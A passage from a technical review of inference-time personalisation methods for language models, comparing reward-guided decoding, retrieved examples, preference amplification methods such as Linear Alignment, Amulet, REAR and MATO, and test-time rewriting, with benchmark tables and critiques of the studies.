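On PRISM, where tastes vary more and each person made few choices, no personal reward model beat the pooled one. Over the full test set, the pooled model ranked 64.5% of pairs correctly, PReF 62.7% and the two versions of LoRe 56.5% and 60.3%. Policy accuracy again correlated only weakly with reward accuracy (τ between 0.17 and 0.29). Rezk and colleagues measured policy accuracy on one pair per user, 139 in total, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

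These results conflict with the 10-point gain over a shared reward that LoRe's developers reported on PRISM. According to Rezk and colleagues, LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce that gain because of errors in how it prepares the data. Their own version isn't a full replication, because it started from a 0.5-billion-parameter language model with no reward-model training, whereas the original started from a strong general reward model.

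### Examples wrote better titles

Only Pref-LaMP tests what the systems write. The table shows ROUGE-1 by the size of the frozen model.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guidance, LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guidance, pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guidance, GenARM | 40.8 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| Eight random examples | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
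| Eight retrieved examples | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

LoRe's score of 46.0 is the highest for any reward model at 7 billion parameters. The retrieved examples are the user's past choices whose abstracts are most similar to the new one. Using them in the prompt raised the score by 3.4 points over no adaptation, or roughly one more correct word in every three ten-word titles. Reward guidance raised it by half a point, or one more correct word in every twenty such titles.

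Examples help only if the model is capable enough to use them. At 0.5 billion parameters, random examples lowered ROUGE-1 by 2 points. Retrieved examples barely changed it, though they slightly improved ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account. At 1.5 billion, reward guidance was still ahead on both measures. The benefit of retrieved examples then grew with each increase in model size, and at 7 billion it was still growing as Rezk and colleagues added more examples. They tested no larger models, so it is unclear how far this continues, but current commercial models are far more capable than any in the study.

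Neither kind of ranking accuracy predicted these scores. Across methods, both correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1 at every model size. The clearest example is a second pooled reward model, which averages its scores over all the tokens in an answer. At 7 billion parameters, it had the highest policy accuracy of any guided method, about 78%, but its titles scored 38.9, well below the unguided model's.

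### When a reward model grades its own output

Rezk and colleagues also repeated a common evaluation, in which the reward model that guided the text is used to compare it with unguided text. At 7 billion parameters, GenARM's reward model scored its guided titles higher than the unguided ones 99.8% of the time, even though the guided titles had slightly lower ROUGE-1. The figure was 99.9% for the pooled reward model and 73.7% for LoRe's.

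This evaluation is circular because guidance selects tokens that the reward model scores highly. Suppose a reward model has learned only that good titles contain a colon. Guidance will add colons, the reward model will score nearly every guided title higher, and the win rate will approach 100% whether or not the researcher likes colons.

Ranking accuracy avoids this problem because someone else wrote the answers. ROUGE avoids it because the reference text is the user's own.

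LoRe, the pooled reward model and a variant of MPU had reward accuracies of 66%, 85% and 67%, but at 7 billion parameters the titles generated with them had almost the same scores on ROUGE-1 (45.97, 45.96 and 45.92), on ROUGE-L and on a measure of similarity in meaning. Rezk and colleagues take this as evidence that reward accuracy doesn't matter for generation. It could also mean that the rewards hardly affected the wording, and that the shared half-point gain came from something else in the decoding procedure, such as always taking the highest-scoring token. But that would not easily explain the pooled model's 99.9% win rate, unless all the guided titles differed from the unguided ones in some small, consistent way, such as formatting.

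### How far the result extends

Pref-LaMP tests only one task, writing a paper's title from its abstract. The answers are short, and the abstract largely determines what the title should say. Researchers also reuse terms from one paper to the next, so a retrieved title may simply supply words that appear in the new one. An explanation of mortgages offers many more choices of length, structure and tone, and past examples might help more with it than with titles, or less.

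The study also lacks a control with other people's examples, so it is unclear whether it matters that the same person wrote the titles. Any eight titles from the same field would show the model what such titles look like, and some of the gain probably comes from that. Topic similarity does matter, since retrieved examples beat random ones from the same user by 1.5 points at 7 billion parameters.

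A title from a different paper usually describes the wrong findings, so a reward model can reject it by comparing it with the abstract, without any information about the author. The pooled model ranked 85% of pairs correctly, as many as the best personal model. But every title the frozen model generates is about the right paper, so a reward model that has learned only to match titles with abstracts is little help in choosing among them. This may explain much of the gap between performance at ranking titles and at writing them.

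*Personalized RewardBench* supports this explanation. Both answers in each of its pairs are competent and differ mainly in whether they meet the needs the user described. Human raters gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting those needs and the rejected ones about 1.5, while the gaps in general quality were at most 0.7. Reward-model accuracy on these pairs predicted the results of best-of-N and reinforcement learning better than accuracy on earlier benchmarks did. So reward accuracy may be more useful than Rezk and colleagues conclude, if the pairs used to measure it isolate personal preference.

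Some of the personal reward models also ranked answers poorly before they were used for guidance. On Pref-LaMP, PReF ranked 51% of pairs correctly and VPL 44%, no better than guessing. PReF needs overlapping judgments from different users, which are missing from real PRISM conversations and from Pref-LaMP, where each title has one author. PReF also originally scored pairs of answers, so Rezk and colleagues had to modify it to score a single unfinished answer. The change is mathematically harmless, but it required a new way to set the starting weights. Their results therefore show how PReF performs on sparse real data, and don't refute its results on the dense simulated data it was designed for.

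All the reward models on Pref-LaMP had 0.5 billion parameters, whereas GenARM's developers used 7 billion. However, Rezk and colleagues chose the guidance weight λ partly by its effect on ROUGE-1, which should have helped the guided methods.

The study's results don't show whether examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning. The study includes P-DPO, which fine-tunes the language model on preference pairs together with a few learned inputs for each user. But P-DPO's scores are identical at all four model sizes, to two decimal places, and so is the variation between runs. The smallest model's scores most likely appear in all four tables. P-DPO's ROUGE-1 of 40.65 is slightly better than no adaptation at 0.5 billion parameters, but it can't be used to judge a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

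### Why choosing among whole titles worked better

Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-N because they considered it too slow, although a system can generate the answers in parallel. Zhang and He tested best-of-30 on tasks including the one that supplied Pref-LaMP's titles. On that task, choosing among the 30 answers with a personal reward model raised the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L from 0.381 to 0.430. That is a gain of nearly 5 points on the scale used above, compared with half a point for token-by-token guidance on much the same material.

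Best-of-N scores only complete titles, while guidance acts during generation. Ma and colleagues used the same small ranking network for both methods, which makes the comparison more direct. For guidance, they intervened only where the frozen model was uncertain about the next token. They calculated which change in the model's internal state would raise the ranker's score most, then raised the model's scores for the tokens that matched that change. On seven of nine datasets, guidance scored between a single random answer and the best of four. On titles, guidance scored 0.382 on ROUGE-L and best-of-64 scored 0.396.

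Even that may overstate what guidance achieved. When Ma and colleagues changed the guidance strength tenfold, the average score for titles stayed at 0.3819, so the ranker can't have changed many titles. Guidance also always took the top token, while best-of-N sampled at random. That difference alone could account for much of guidance's lead over a single random answer. It could also explain why guidance beat best-of-64 on rewriting tweets, the only dataset where it did so.

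Scoring whole answers isn't enough by itself, though. Ma and colleagues also used four general-purpose reward models, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each, to score the pools of 64 answers. On titles, the best of these closed only 2% of the gap between a random answer and the best one in the pool, and none closed more than 23% on any dataset. Ma and colleagues' own ranker, with at most 30 million parameters, closed between 12% and 66%. Like the reward models of Zhang and He, it was trained on the frozen model's own answers, the same kind of text it had to rank. The reward models on Pref-LaMP were trained on titles of other papers, not on the near-misses that a language model produces.

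The training target therefore seems to matter most, and it also makes the best-of-N results look better than they otherwise might. Both studies trained on ROUGE and evaluated with it, whereas the reward models on Pref-LaMP learned only from preference pairs. Ma and colleagues' ranker also had the highest BLEU, the other overlap score, on all nine datasets.

The amount of data per user differs as well. Zhang and He worked with users who had written hundreds of texts, and generated 30 answers for each training prompt. The new users on Pref-LaMP had about 49 pairs each, including some held back for testing. It is less clear how much this matters, since Ma and colleagues' ranker did well without any weights for individual users.

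Prompting and selection can be used together, however. In the main experiments of both best-of-N studies, the prompt already contained text from the user's history or a summary of it, and selection improved on whatever the prompt had achieved. It is hard to tell how much examples contributed there. In Zhang and He's results, a random headline scored 0.112 with a description of the user in the prompt, between 0.13 and 0.19 with examples, and 0.376 with both. Nothing in the method explains such a jump, but some of the prompts may have contained the headline the model was supposed to write.

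### Where prompting has done worse

Two other studies are less favourable to prompting. In *PrefReward* (2026), a method that turns a user's preferences into a reward during decoding beat prompting with retrieved history on all three measures, with Llama2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2B-IT as the frozen models. The paper attributes this to irrelevant retrieved texts and the difficulty of picking up a lasting style from them. Both models are old and one is small, so the result fits the pattern on Pref-LaMP, where the smallest models gained nothing from examples. Retrieval can also fail with a strong model if it finds the wrong texts. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) identifies retriever quality as the main constraint on this approach.

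The result in *PRISM-X* (2026) is more worrying because real people made the choices. Participants chose a model with information about them in its system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) less often than the same model without it. The odds ratio was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.92), which in a two-way choice would mean picking the personalised answer about 44% of the time.

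This is consistent with the results on titles, because the prompt here held facts about the person rather than their earlier choices. A model that knows someone's background may bring it up where it isn't relevant, or guess wrongly what it implies, whereas an example shows directly what the person liked. The finding still matters for commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, which let users save instructions and personal details for later conversations, because saving more information about a user won't necessarily make the answers better.

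### What the examples cost

An abstract with two titles takes roughly 250 tokens, so eight such examples add about 2,000 tokens to the prompt. The model still needs one forward pass per generated token, compared with two for GenARM. It also processes the whole prompt in parallel, so the user hardly notices the extra length. In the timings from *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, generation with eight examples took only 7% longer than with one.

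The load on the service increases more than the delay suggests. For a 15-token title based on a 250-token abstract, adding eight examples multiplies the number of tokens the model must process by about eight. On a busy system, this leaves less capacity for other users. The relative increase is smaller for a long answer to a short question.

Caching can remove most of the repeated work. In the usual kind of language model, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if a user's examples always come first and never change, the system can process them once, save the results and start each new request from there. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the saved results take about 57 kilobytes per token, or about 115 megabytes for 2,000 tokens, which is more storage than many adapters need. A service with a million users would probably keep them only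 for those currently active.

Retrieval undermines this saving because it picks different examples for each question, so the saved results no longer match. The model must reprocess even an example it has processed before if different text now precedes it. On Pref-LaMP with the largest model, a developer would therefore have to weigh the 1.5 points that retrieval gained over random examples against the time and computation needed to process 2,000 tokens afresh for each question.

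### Replacing examples with a few words

*EXACT* keeps the retrieval but shortens what goes into the prompt. It starts from 42 attributes, such as "direct", "concise" and "analytic", much like the list that Drift uses. For each of the user's past choices, it looks for a set A of three attributes that makes the frozen model favour the chosen answer y_w over the rejected one y_l as strongly as possible:

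log π(y_w | x, A) − log π(y_l | x, A).

Trying every set of three attributes would take 11,480 trials, so the system adds one attribute at a time, always the one that raises the difference most. This takes 42 + 41 + 40 = 123 trials and, in a check against all possible sets, reached 90% to 97% of the best value. Each trial scores two answers for each past choice, so for a user with 16 past choices the system runs nearly 4,000 forward passes before it gives the first personalised answer.

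When a new question arrives, the system finds the most similar past question and appends that question's three attributes to the prompt. It uses only the nearest question because one person's tastes vary by topic. One user in the data preferred a plain, factual summary of a post about wedding invitations but a detailed narrative for one about an insurance claim, so a single profile would be wrong for one of the two posts.

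Finding the similar question took 5.27% of the total time per answer, so the method takes about 1.06 times as long as ordinary generation. The share would be higher for answers shorter than the 200 to 300 tokens allowed in the tests, because the search time doesn't depend on the answer's length. These figures exclude the preparation for each user. The attributes add only a few tokens.

With *EXACT*, frozen models ranked 60% to 67% of held-out pairs correctly, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 54% to 64% when the prompt contained the user's whole history. Using one fixed set of attributes for every question lowered accuracy on the summarisation data by 6.5 to 9 points. However, the fixed set was the one with the highest score on the training data, and a set that worked reasonably well across all past choices would have been a fairer comparison.

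The reported precision is also hard to believe. On PRISM, each run tested ten users with about four held-out pairs each. With so few pairs, chance alone should make accuracy vary by around 7 points between runs, but the reported standard deviations are 1 point or less.

For generated text, Gemini 3 Flash was given each user's past choices and compared personalised answers with unpersonalised ones. *EXACT* won 72% to 78% of these comparisons, Drift 66% to 69%, and a personal reward model 64% to 71%. The test had only ten users, and it left out the method that did best on Pref-LaMP, which retrieves a handful of similar past choices and puts them in the prompt unchanged. Three attributes take much less compute to process than eight examples, but they can express only what the list of 42 contains.

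## Amplifying a stated preference by comparing the model with and without it

*EXACT* picks attributes by how much they make the frozen model favour answers the user chose. A system can steer a new answer with the same kind of comparison, by running the frozen model on the question alone and again with preference text added. If the text makes a word more likely, the word probably suits the preference, so the system raises its probability further.

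For a question x, preference text p and candidate token v, the amplified score is

log π(v|x) + λ · [log π(v|x,p) − log π(v|x)],

where both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. At λ = 0 the score ignores the preference, and at λ = 1 it equals the log-probability from ordinary prompting. A larger λ exaggerates the effect of the preference text.

Suppose the frozen model opens the mortgage answer with "There" 60% of the time and "You" 40%, and the instruction "three sentences, with a sum" changes these to 45% and 55%. With λ = 3, the weight for "There" is 0.6 × (0.45/0.60)³ = 0.25 and the weight for "You" is 0.4 × (0.55/0.40)³ = 1.04, so the system picks "You" 80% of the time.

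The difference in brackets acts as a reward. If the prompted model stands in for the ideal distribution π*, the difference equals the reward in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO formula, without its constant term and divided by β. Drift uses the same kind of difference to score its attributes. This approach doesn't require training a reward model or collecting preference pairs, but the user has to be able to state the preference, and the model has to interpret it correctly.

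### Linear Alignment: one step in the direction of the preference

Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Alignment*, present the amplification as an approximation to preference training. Let μ₀ be the list of scores that the frozen model gives to all possible next tokens, and let Q(μ) be the unknown value to the user of replacing them with μ. Near μ₀,

Q(μ) ≈ Q(μ₀) + g · (μ − μ₀),

where g is the gradient of Q at μ₀. If μ must stay within a distance d of μ₀, the best choice is to move the whole distance in the direction of g:

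μ* = μ₀ + d · g/|g|.

This is a closed-form update, so one calculation replaces the many small steps of training. Because g is unknown, Gao and colleagues use the difference between the model's outputs with and without the preference text in its place, and they set the step size by hand. If the outputs are log-probabilities, the result is the amplified score above, with λ as the step size. The mathematics shows how to move once the direction is known, but not that this direction is the right one, because the method defines the gradient as that difference.

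The Linear Alignment paper introduces a test of personal preferences with 536 questions from described users, on topics such as careers and diet. Linear Alignment raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66.1% to 77.2%, but Llama-2-7B's only from 53.8% to 57.1%. For Mistral, accuracy rose until the step size reached about 3 and then changed little. GPT-4 scored 91.1% without amplification, so switching to a stronger model helped more. In a separate test of general helpfulness and harmlessness, the method's win rate over ordinary decoding fell as the models got larger.

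### Amulet: sixty steps for every token

In Zhang, Bai and colleagues' *Amulet* (2025), the choice of each token is a separate online learning problem, in which a system revises its decision repeatedly as it receives new information. The starting point π₁ is the distribution from ordinary prompting. In round t, Amulet measures how far the current distribution π_t has moved from the model without the preference:

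u_t(v) = α · [log π_t(v) − log π(v|x)].

It then looks for a new distribution that does well on all the u's so far. One KL penalty, with weight κ for each round, keeps the new distribution close to π₁, and another, with weight 1/η, keeps it close to π_t. The exact solution is

π_{t+1}(v) ∝ exp( [η(u₁(v) + … + u_t(v)) + κηt · log π₁(v) + log π_t(v)] / (κηt + 1) ).

This looks much more elaborate than Linear Alignment, but every term is a combination of the same two lists of log-probabilities, with and without the preference text. After any number of rounds, the result is therefore the amplified score from the beginning of this section with some value of λ. Substituting it into the update gives λ₁ = 1 and

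λ_{t+1} = [ηα(λ₁ + … + λ_t) + κηt + λ_t] / (κηt + 1).

This formula doesn't depend on the question, the user or the token, so a developer could calculate λ once and skip the iterations. With the settings Zhang, Bai and colleagues chose (α = κ = 2 and η = 10), λ is about 4.5 at round 20, 5.6 at round 60 and 6.1 at round 100.

The paper proves that the updates converge when η(1 + κ) is less than 1, but with these settings that quantity is 30. When α equals κ, λ keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This fits the experiments, in which most runs did best with 40 to 80 rounds and then got worse.

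A λ of 5.6 is a strong setting for choosing single tokens. In the mortgage example, the system opens with "You" 95% of the time at this setting. But if the preference text also raised the probability of "Behold" from 0.01% to 0.1%, the weight of "Behold" would be 0.0001 × 10^5.6, or about 40, compared with 2.4 for "You", and the answer would open with "Behold" about 94% of the time. ARGS avoids this problem by considering only the frozen model's most likely tokens, whereas Amulet's update covers the whole vocabulary.

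The sample answers in the paper contain exaggerations of this sort. When asked to be as verbose as possible about travel scams, the model addressed "peripatetic individuals" and used the non-word "unwavelmable". When asked for a sycophantic answer about the best phone brand, it heavily praised the user and called the Samsung Galaxy a "paragon". Without the preference text, it compared several manufacturers.

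In its developers' own tests, however, Amulet usually scored highest. They combined four models, four sets of questions and four preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting), and scored the answers with ArmoRM, the reward model that Qu and colleagues also used for T-POP. Amulet had the highest score in 75% of the 64 combinations, Linear Alignment in 20%, and simply stating the preference in the prompt in 2%. With four other preferences, such as formal and sycophantic, Amulet scored highest in 57.8% of combinations.

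The size of the gain depended heavily on the model. For "creative", the average scores were:

| Model | Ordinary answer | Preference in the prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o also preferred Amulet's answers. On one set of questions, it chose them over Linear Alignment's at least 61.7% of the time for every preference, averaged over the four models. Neither evaluator was used to guide the generation of the answers, so the evaluation isn't circular. But each preference was a single adjective, and the models were told to make their answers fit it as much as possible. An evaluator that judges answers by that adjective will reward exaggeration that a real user might find tiresome.

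### REAR: comparing finished answers

*REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies the comparison to finished answers, without changing how tokens are generated. This is best-of-N with the preference text in the prompt and a score from the frozen model.

The derivation assumes that the frozen model already behaves optimally for some hidden reward. Under the standard theory, the reward for answering the question is then

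r₀(y) = β log π(y|x) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every answer to that question. With the preference text in the prompt, the model behaves optimally for a different reward:

r(y) = β log π(y|x,p) + another constant.

The difference r − r₀ is the part of the reward that comes from the preference. An ordinary prompted model counts this part once. If it gives the preference too little weight, the remedy is to count it λ times:

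r₀(y) + λ · [r(y) − r₀(y)].

Substituting the two formulas, dropping the constants and dividing by β gives the REAR score:

S(y) = log π(y|x) + λ · [log π(y|x,p) − log π(y|x)].

Zhang, Wang and colleagues work this out token by token. Each token's reward then includes the value of the text before the token is added minus the value of the text with it added. When the rewards are summed over a whole answer, these values cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt, so they don't affect the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

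As with Linear Alignment, much of the argument rests on a definition, since the preference reward is defined as the difference between two other rewards. Real models also aren't exactly optimal for any reward, so only experiments can show whether the score tracks what a user wants.

Suppose the system has three answers to the mortgage question. Answer A has three sentences and a sum, B has five paragraphs and no sum, and C is a list of calculations with no explanation.

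| Answer | Log-probability without the preference | With it | Score, λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −38 | −38 | −34 | 60 |
| B | −36 | −37 | −37 | −39 | −86 |
| C | −60 | −57 | −57 | −51 | 90 |

At λ = 1, B scores highest because it is the model's most likely answer even with the preference in the prompt. The preference text makes A more likely and B less likely, so A scores higher than B once λ exceeds 4/3 and is the top answer at λ = 3. Above λ = 20, C scores higher than A because the preference text raises C's probability the most, even though the model would hardly ever write it.

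The score takes little computation. Generating the answer already produces the log-probabilities with the preference text. To get the log-probabilities without that text, the system runs the model once over the finished answer, processing all the tokens in parallel.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also use the score in a tree search, which builds the answer line by line. The search starts several branches, generates several continuations of each and keeps high-scoring ones that differ from each other. The cancellation that justifies the score works only for complete answers. Like GenARM's sampling rule, the score for a partial answer does not account for the text still to come.

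### What REAR gained

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B with N = 16 and a tree search of about the same size. PrefEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a model follows preferences that came up earlier in the conversation. In a typical case, a user who dislikes gamified learning asks for enjoyable ways to study maths, and an answer that recommends maths games fails. In the explicit part, the user states the preference outright. GPT-4.1 checks whether each answer is helpful, whether it contains hallucinations and whether it violates the preference. In the implicit parts, the model must infer the preference and either write an answer or choose the best of four.

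| Method | Explicit | Implicit, choice of four | Implicit, written | Seconds per answer | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 67.0 | 71.5 | 12.0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Best-of-16, REAR | 74.1 | 78.2 | 16.2 | 2.80 | 14 |
| Best-of-16, model judges its own answers | 69.0 | 74.7 | 12.9 | 4.00 | 20 |
| Best-of-16, separate reward model | – | – | – | 4.70 | 23.5 |
| Linear Alignment | 64.2 | 78.0 | 12.8 | 6.19 | 31 |
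| Tree search, REAR | 77.7 | 78.6 | 19.1 | 9.60 | 48 |
| Amulet | 68.5 | 70.4 | 13.1 | 18.34 | 92 |

Every method, including ordinary decoding, has the preference in the conversation, so REAR's gains come on top of prompting. The scoring method seems to contribute more to these gains than the extra answers do. When the model judged its own 16 answers by replying "Yes" or "No" to whether each was good, the explicit score rose by only 2 points, compared with 7 for REAR. Best-of-16 with REAR also beat best-of-16 with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks, though the paper reports this comparison only in a chart.

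Linear Alignment came within a point of REAR at choosing among four answers, but did worse than ordinary decoding on the explicit preferences, where it had to write an answer.

REAR's gains were much smaller on Multifaceted Bench, which grades answers against detailed instructions about style and content. Ordinary decoding scored 75.3 there, compared with 76.3 for best-of-16 and 76.8 for tree search. The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B without new settings. On explicit preferences, that model scored 74.6 with ordinary decoding, 78.4 with best-of-16 and 86.4 with tree search.

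### Slowdowns that mostly reflect the software

The times in the table are reciprocals of throughput, so the slowdowns don't show how much longer a user would wait. Ordinary decoding is listed at 0.20 seconds because a machine with eight GPUs completed 5 answers per second. The machine was working on many answers at once, so each one took longer than 0.20 seconds to write. Similarly, the 14-fold slowdown means that the machine completes one fourteenth as many answers, which is about what one would expect when it generates 16 for each one it returns. With the 16 answers running in parallel, one user's wait may rise by much less than 14-fold.

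The comparison is also unfair to Linear Alignment and Amulet. Both ran on the code that Amulet's developers had released, while the other methods ran on vLLM, an engine designed to serve many requests efficiently. Other measurements of the same two methods give very different slowdowns:

| Timing from | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, one request at a time | 1.08 | – |
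| Amulet's developers, unoptimised code | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| REAR's developers, against vLLM | 31 | 92 |

Gao and colleagues measured 46 tokens per second for ordinary decoding and 42.4 for Linear Alignment. The method needs two forward passes per token, which can run in parallel when the system is handling only one request. On a busy system, the slowdown should be closer to twofold.

Amulet needs the same two passes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured 21 milliseconds per token for ordinary decoding, 102 for Amulet before any updates, and 113 with 60 rounds of updates (T = 60). The updates therefore add only about 11 milliseconds, which supports the conference abstract's claim that they take "negligible" time. Most of the remaining slowdown probably comes from the code, which lacks the caching and parallel processing of the software used for ordinary decoding.

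With equally good software, Linear Alignment and Amulet should therefore need far less computation than REAR, since they make about two passes per token and REAR makes sixteen or more. REAR produces better responses and can use existing software without changes, but like other best-of-N methods, it can't stream its output.

### More preference, less help

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how the results change with λ. On the explicit preferences in PrefEval, the overall scores were:

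| Method | λ = 3 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| Tree search | 77.4 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.1 |

They then split the score into how well the answer respected the preference and how helpful it was. As λ rose, the preference score went up and helpfulness went down. This is the change from A to C in the mortgage example. With a very large λ, the system chooses an answer almost entirely by how much the preference text raised its probability, even if it isn't a natural response to the question.

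The usual setting was λ = 20, but the tree search's score of 77.7 in the main results came from λ = 3. Choosing λ on held-out data instead gave the same value as in the main results in seven of eight cases. The differences between settings are also small compared with the gain over ordinary decoding.

REAR works at λ = 20, whereas Linear Alignment did best at about 3 and Amulet's sixty rounds amount to 5.6. REAR can probably use a higher value because it only chooses among 16 answers that the model has already written with ordinary sampling, so it can make an answer at most 16 times as likely. Token-by-token amplification has no such limit, and its errors can build up because the model continues from each odd word it writes. Tree search falls between the two because it makes a choice after every line. On a role-playing test, tree search did best at λ = 1, while best-of-16 did best at λ =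 50.

A large λ could also favour long answers, because the score adds up the differences over all the tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. These differences are positive on average in text written with the preference in the prompt, so longer answers tend to get higher totals. This would hurt a user who asked for three sentences, unless the preference text itself makes long answers unlikely enough to compensate.

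### When the preference is far back in the conversation

PrefEval can also insert unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. The scores on explicit preferences then fall steeply:

| Turns in between | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate tokens | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Ordinary decoding | 67.0 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
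| Best-of-16, REAR | 74.1 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 14.8 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Tree search, REAR | 77.7 | 33.4 | 20.7 | 16.6 | 8.7 | 7.2 |

After five turns, REAR more than doubles the score of ordinary decoding, so the preference must still affect the model's probabilities even when its usual answer doesn't follow it. After 100 turns, ordinary decoding scores 4.0 and the better REAR method only 7.2. By then the preference text hardly changes the model's probabilities, which leaves little to amplify, and probably few if any of the 16 answers follow the preference. Linear Alignment and Amulet ran out of memory in these tests, though this too may be due to their code.

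A simpler remedy would be to save the preference and repeat it just before each question, so that it is never thousands of tokens away. The experiment did not test this alternative. It also used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and current models are likely to keep track of a preference for much longer.

### Several preferences that pull in different directions

A user may want an explanation that is both expert and easy to follow. If one prompt states both preferences, the model may satisfy one and neglect the other, and amplifying their combined effect doesn't correct the imbalance. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the effect of each preference separately in *MATO*.

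For preference k, MATO adds up the log-probability differences over the answer so far, comparing the model with and without that preference in the prompt. The total, R_k, serves as an estimate of how well the answer has met the preference up to this point. The system then picks weights w_k that minimise

Σ w_k R_k + τ · KL(w ‖ w⁰),

where w⁰ holds the weights that the user asked for. The first term shifts weight to preferences with low totals, and the penalty keeps the weights close to the user's. The solution has the same form as the one for the reward objective, but with a minus sign:

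w_k ∝ w_k⁰ · exp(−R_k/τ).

Suppose a user gives equal weight to brevity and a worked sum. Partway through the mortgage answer, the totals are 1 for brevity and 0 for the sum. With τ = 1, the new weights are 0.27 for brevity and 0.73 for the sum, so the next token depends more on the preference for a worked sum.

To choose the token, MATO multiplies the model's distributions under the separate preferences, each raised to the power of its weight, and then multiplies by the distribution for a prompt that contains all the preferences. It then applies Amulet's update to the result, but with gentler settings. The formula for λ gives about 1.9 after MATO's 80 rounds, compared with 5.6 for Amulet.

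The totals are an imperfect guide to which preference the answer has neglected. Some instructions change a model's wording more than others, so their totals grow faster whether or not the answer satisfies the user. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation doesn't make the totals comparable across preferences. When they checked the totals against ratings from two judge models, the ranking accuracy was 66% to 72%. The totals also keep growing as the answer gets longer, so an early imbalance can affect the weights for a long time. In a small test, gradually discounting older tokens gave slightly better results.

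The main test used 945 questions from the Multifaceted dataset, each paired with four preferences, such as a tone and the reader's level of knowledge. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how well each answer met each preference on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B, Claude | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference text | 3.66 | 3.09 | 3.36 | 2.88 |
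| Preferences in the prompt | 4.19 | 3.61 | 3.97 | 3.39 |
| Linear Alignment | 4.19 | 3.59 | 3.87 | 3.29 |
| Amulet | 3.79 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.59 |
| MATO | 4.30 | 3.70 | 4.08 | 3.45 |

Most of the improvement came from putting the preferences in the prompt. Linear Alignment added nothing to this, and MATO added about 0.1. MATO's gain over prompting was larger with Qwen3-32B (4.63 against 4.24, as scored by GPT-4o), but OPAD, an earlier amplification method without separate weights, achieved much of the same gain, scoring 4.57.

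Amulet did worse than the plain prompt everywhere. With Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which it had done best in its developers' tests, its answers met the preferences less well than answers from a model that hadn't been told about them. Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to Amulet's single direction of change, which can't balance several preferences. If they kept its default settings, the strength of the amplification is another likely cause. Four detailed preferences change the model's probabilities more than one adjective does, so the same λ exaggerates them more.

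MATO avoided the loss of helpfulness that REAR showed at high λ. With Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o's ratings for how well the answers addressed the original request were 4.06 for the plain prompt and 4.11 for MATO, but only 3.58 for OPAD. The paper has no such rating for Amulet.

For every token, MATO runs the model once without preferences, once with all of them, and once for each, so four preferences take six forward passes.

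| Preferences | Plain prompt, rating | MATO, rating | Plain prompt, seconds per token | MATO, one pass after another | MATO, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.88 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 3.15 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Running the passes in parallel keeps the wait to about twice that of the plain prompt, but doesn't reduce the total work. Luo and colleagues suggest that a plain prompt may be better for two to four preferences when speed matters.

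## Rewriting an answer after written criticism

REAR, Amulet and MATO change how strongly a preference affects the model's output, but give it no feedback on earlier answers. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TPO, which provides that feedback in writing. A reward model picks out a good answer and a bad one from a first batch. The frozen model writes out how they differ and what to improve, then uses this feedback to write new answers. These can be better than any in the first batch, whereas best-of-N can only choose among the answers it starts with.

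### The loop

For each question, TPO works as follows:

1. The frozen model writes N answers. The reward model scores them, and the system saves the answers and scores in a cache.
2. The system takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from the cache and labels them "chosen" and "rejected". The model explains the strengths and weaknesses of each.
3. The model turns this explanation into instructions for improving the chosen answer.
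4. The model writes N new answers that follow the instructions, and the system scores them and adds them to the cache.
5. After D rounds of steps 2 to 4, the system returns the highest-scoring answer in the cache.

With no rewriting rounds (D = 0), this is ordinary best-of-N. The cache keeps every earlier answer, so extra rounds can't lower the reward of the returned answer, but they can make it worse if the reward model scores answers incorrectly.

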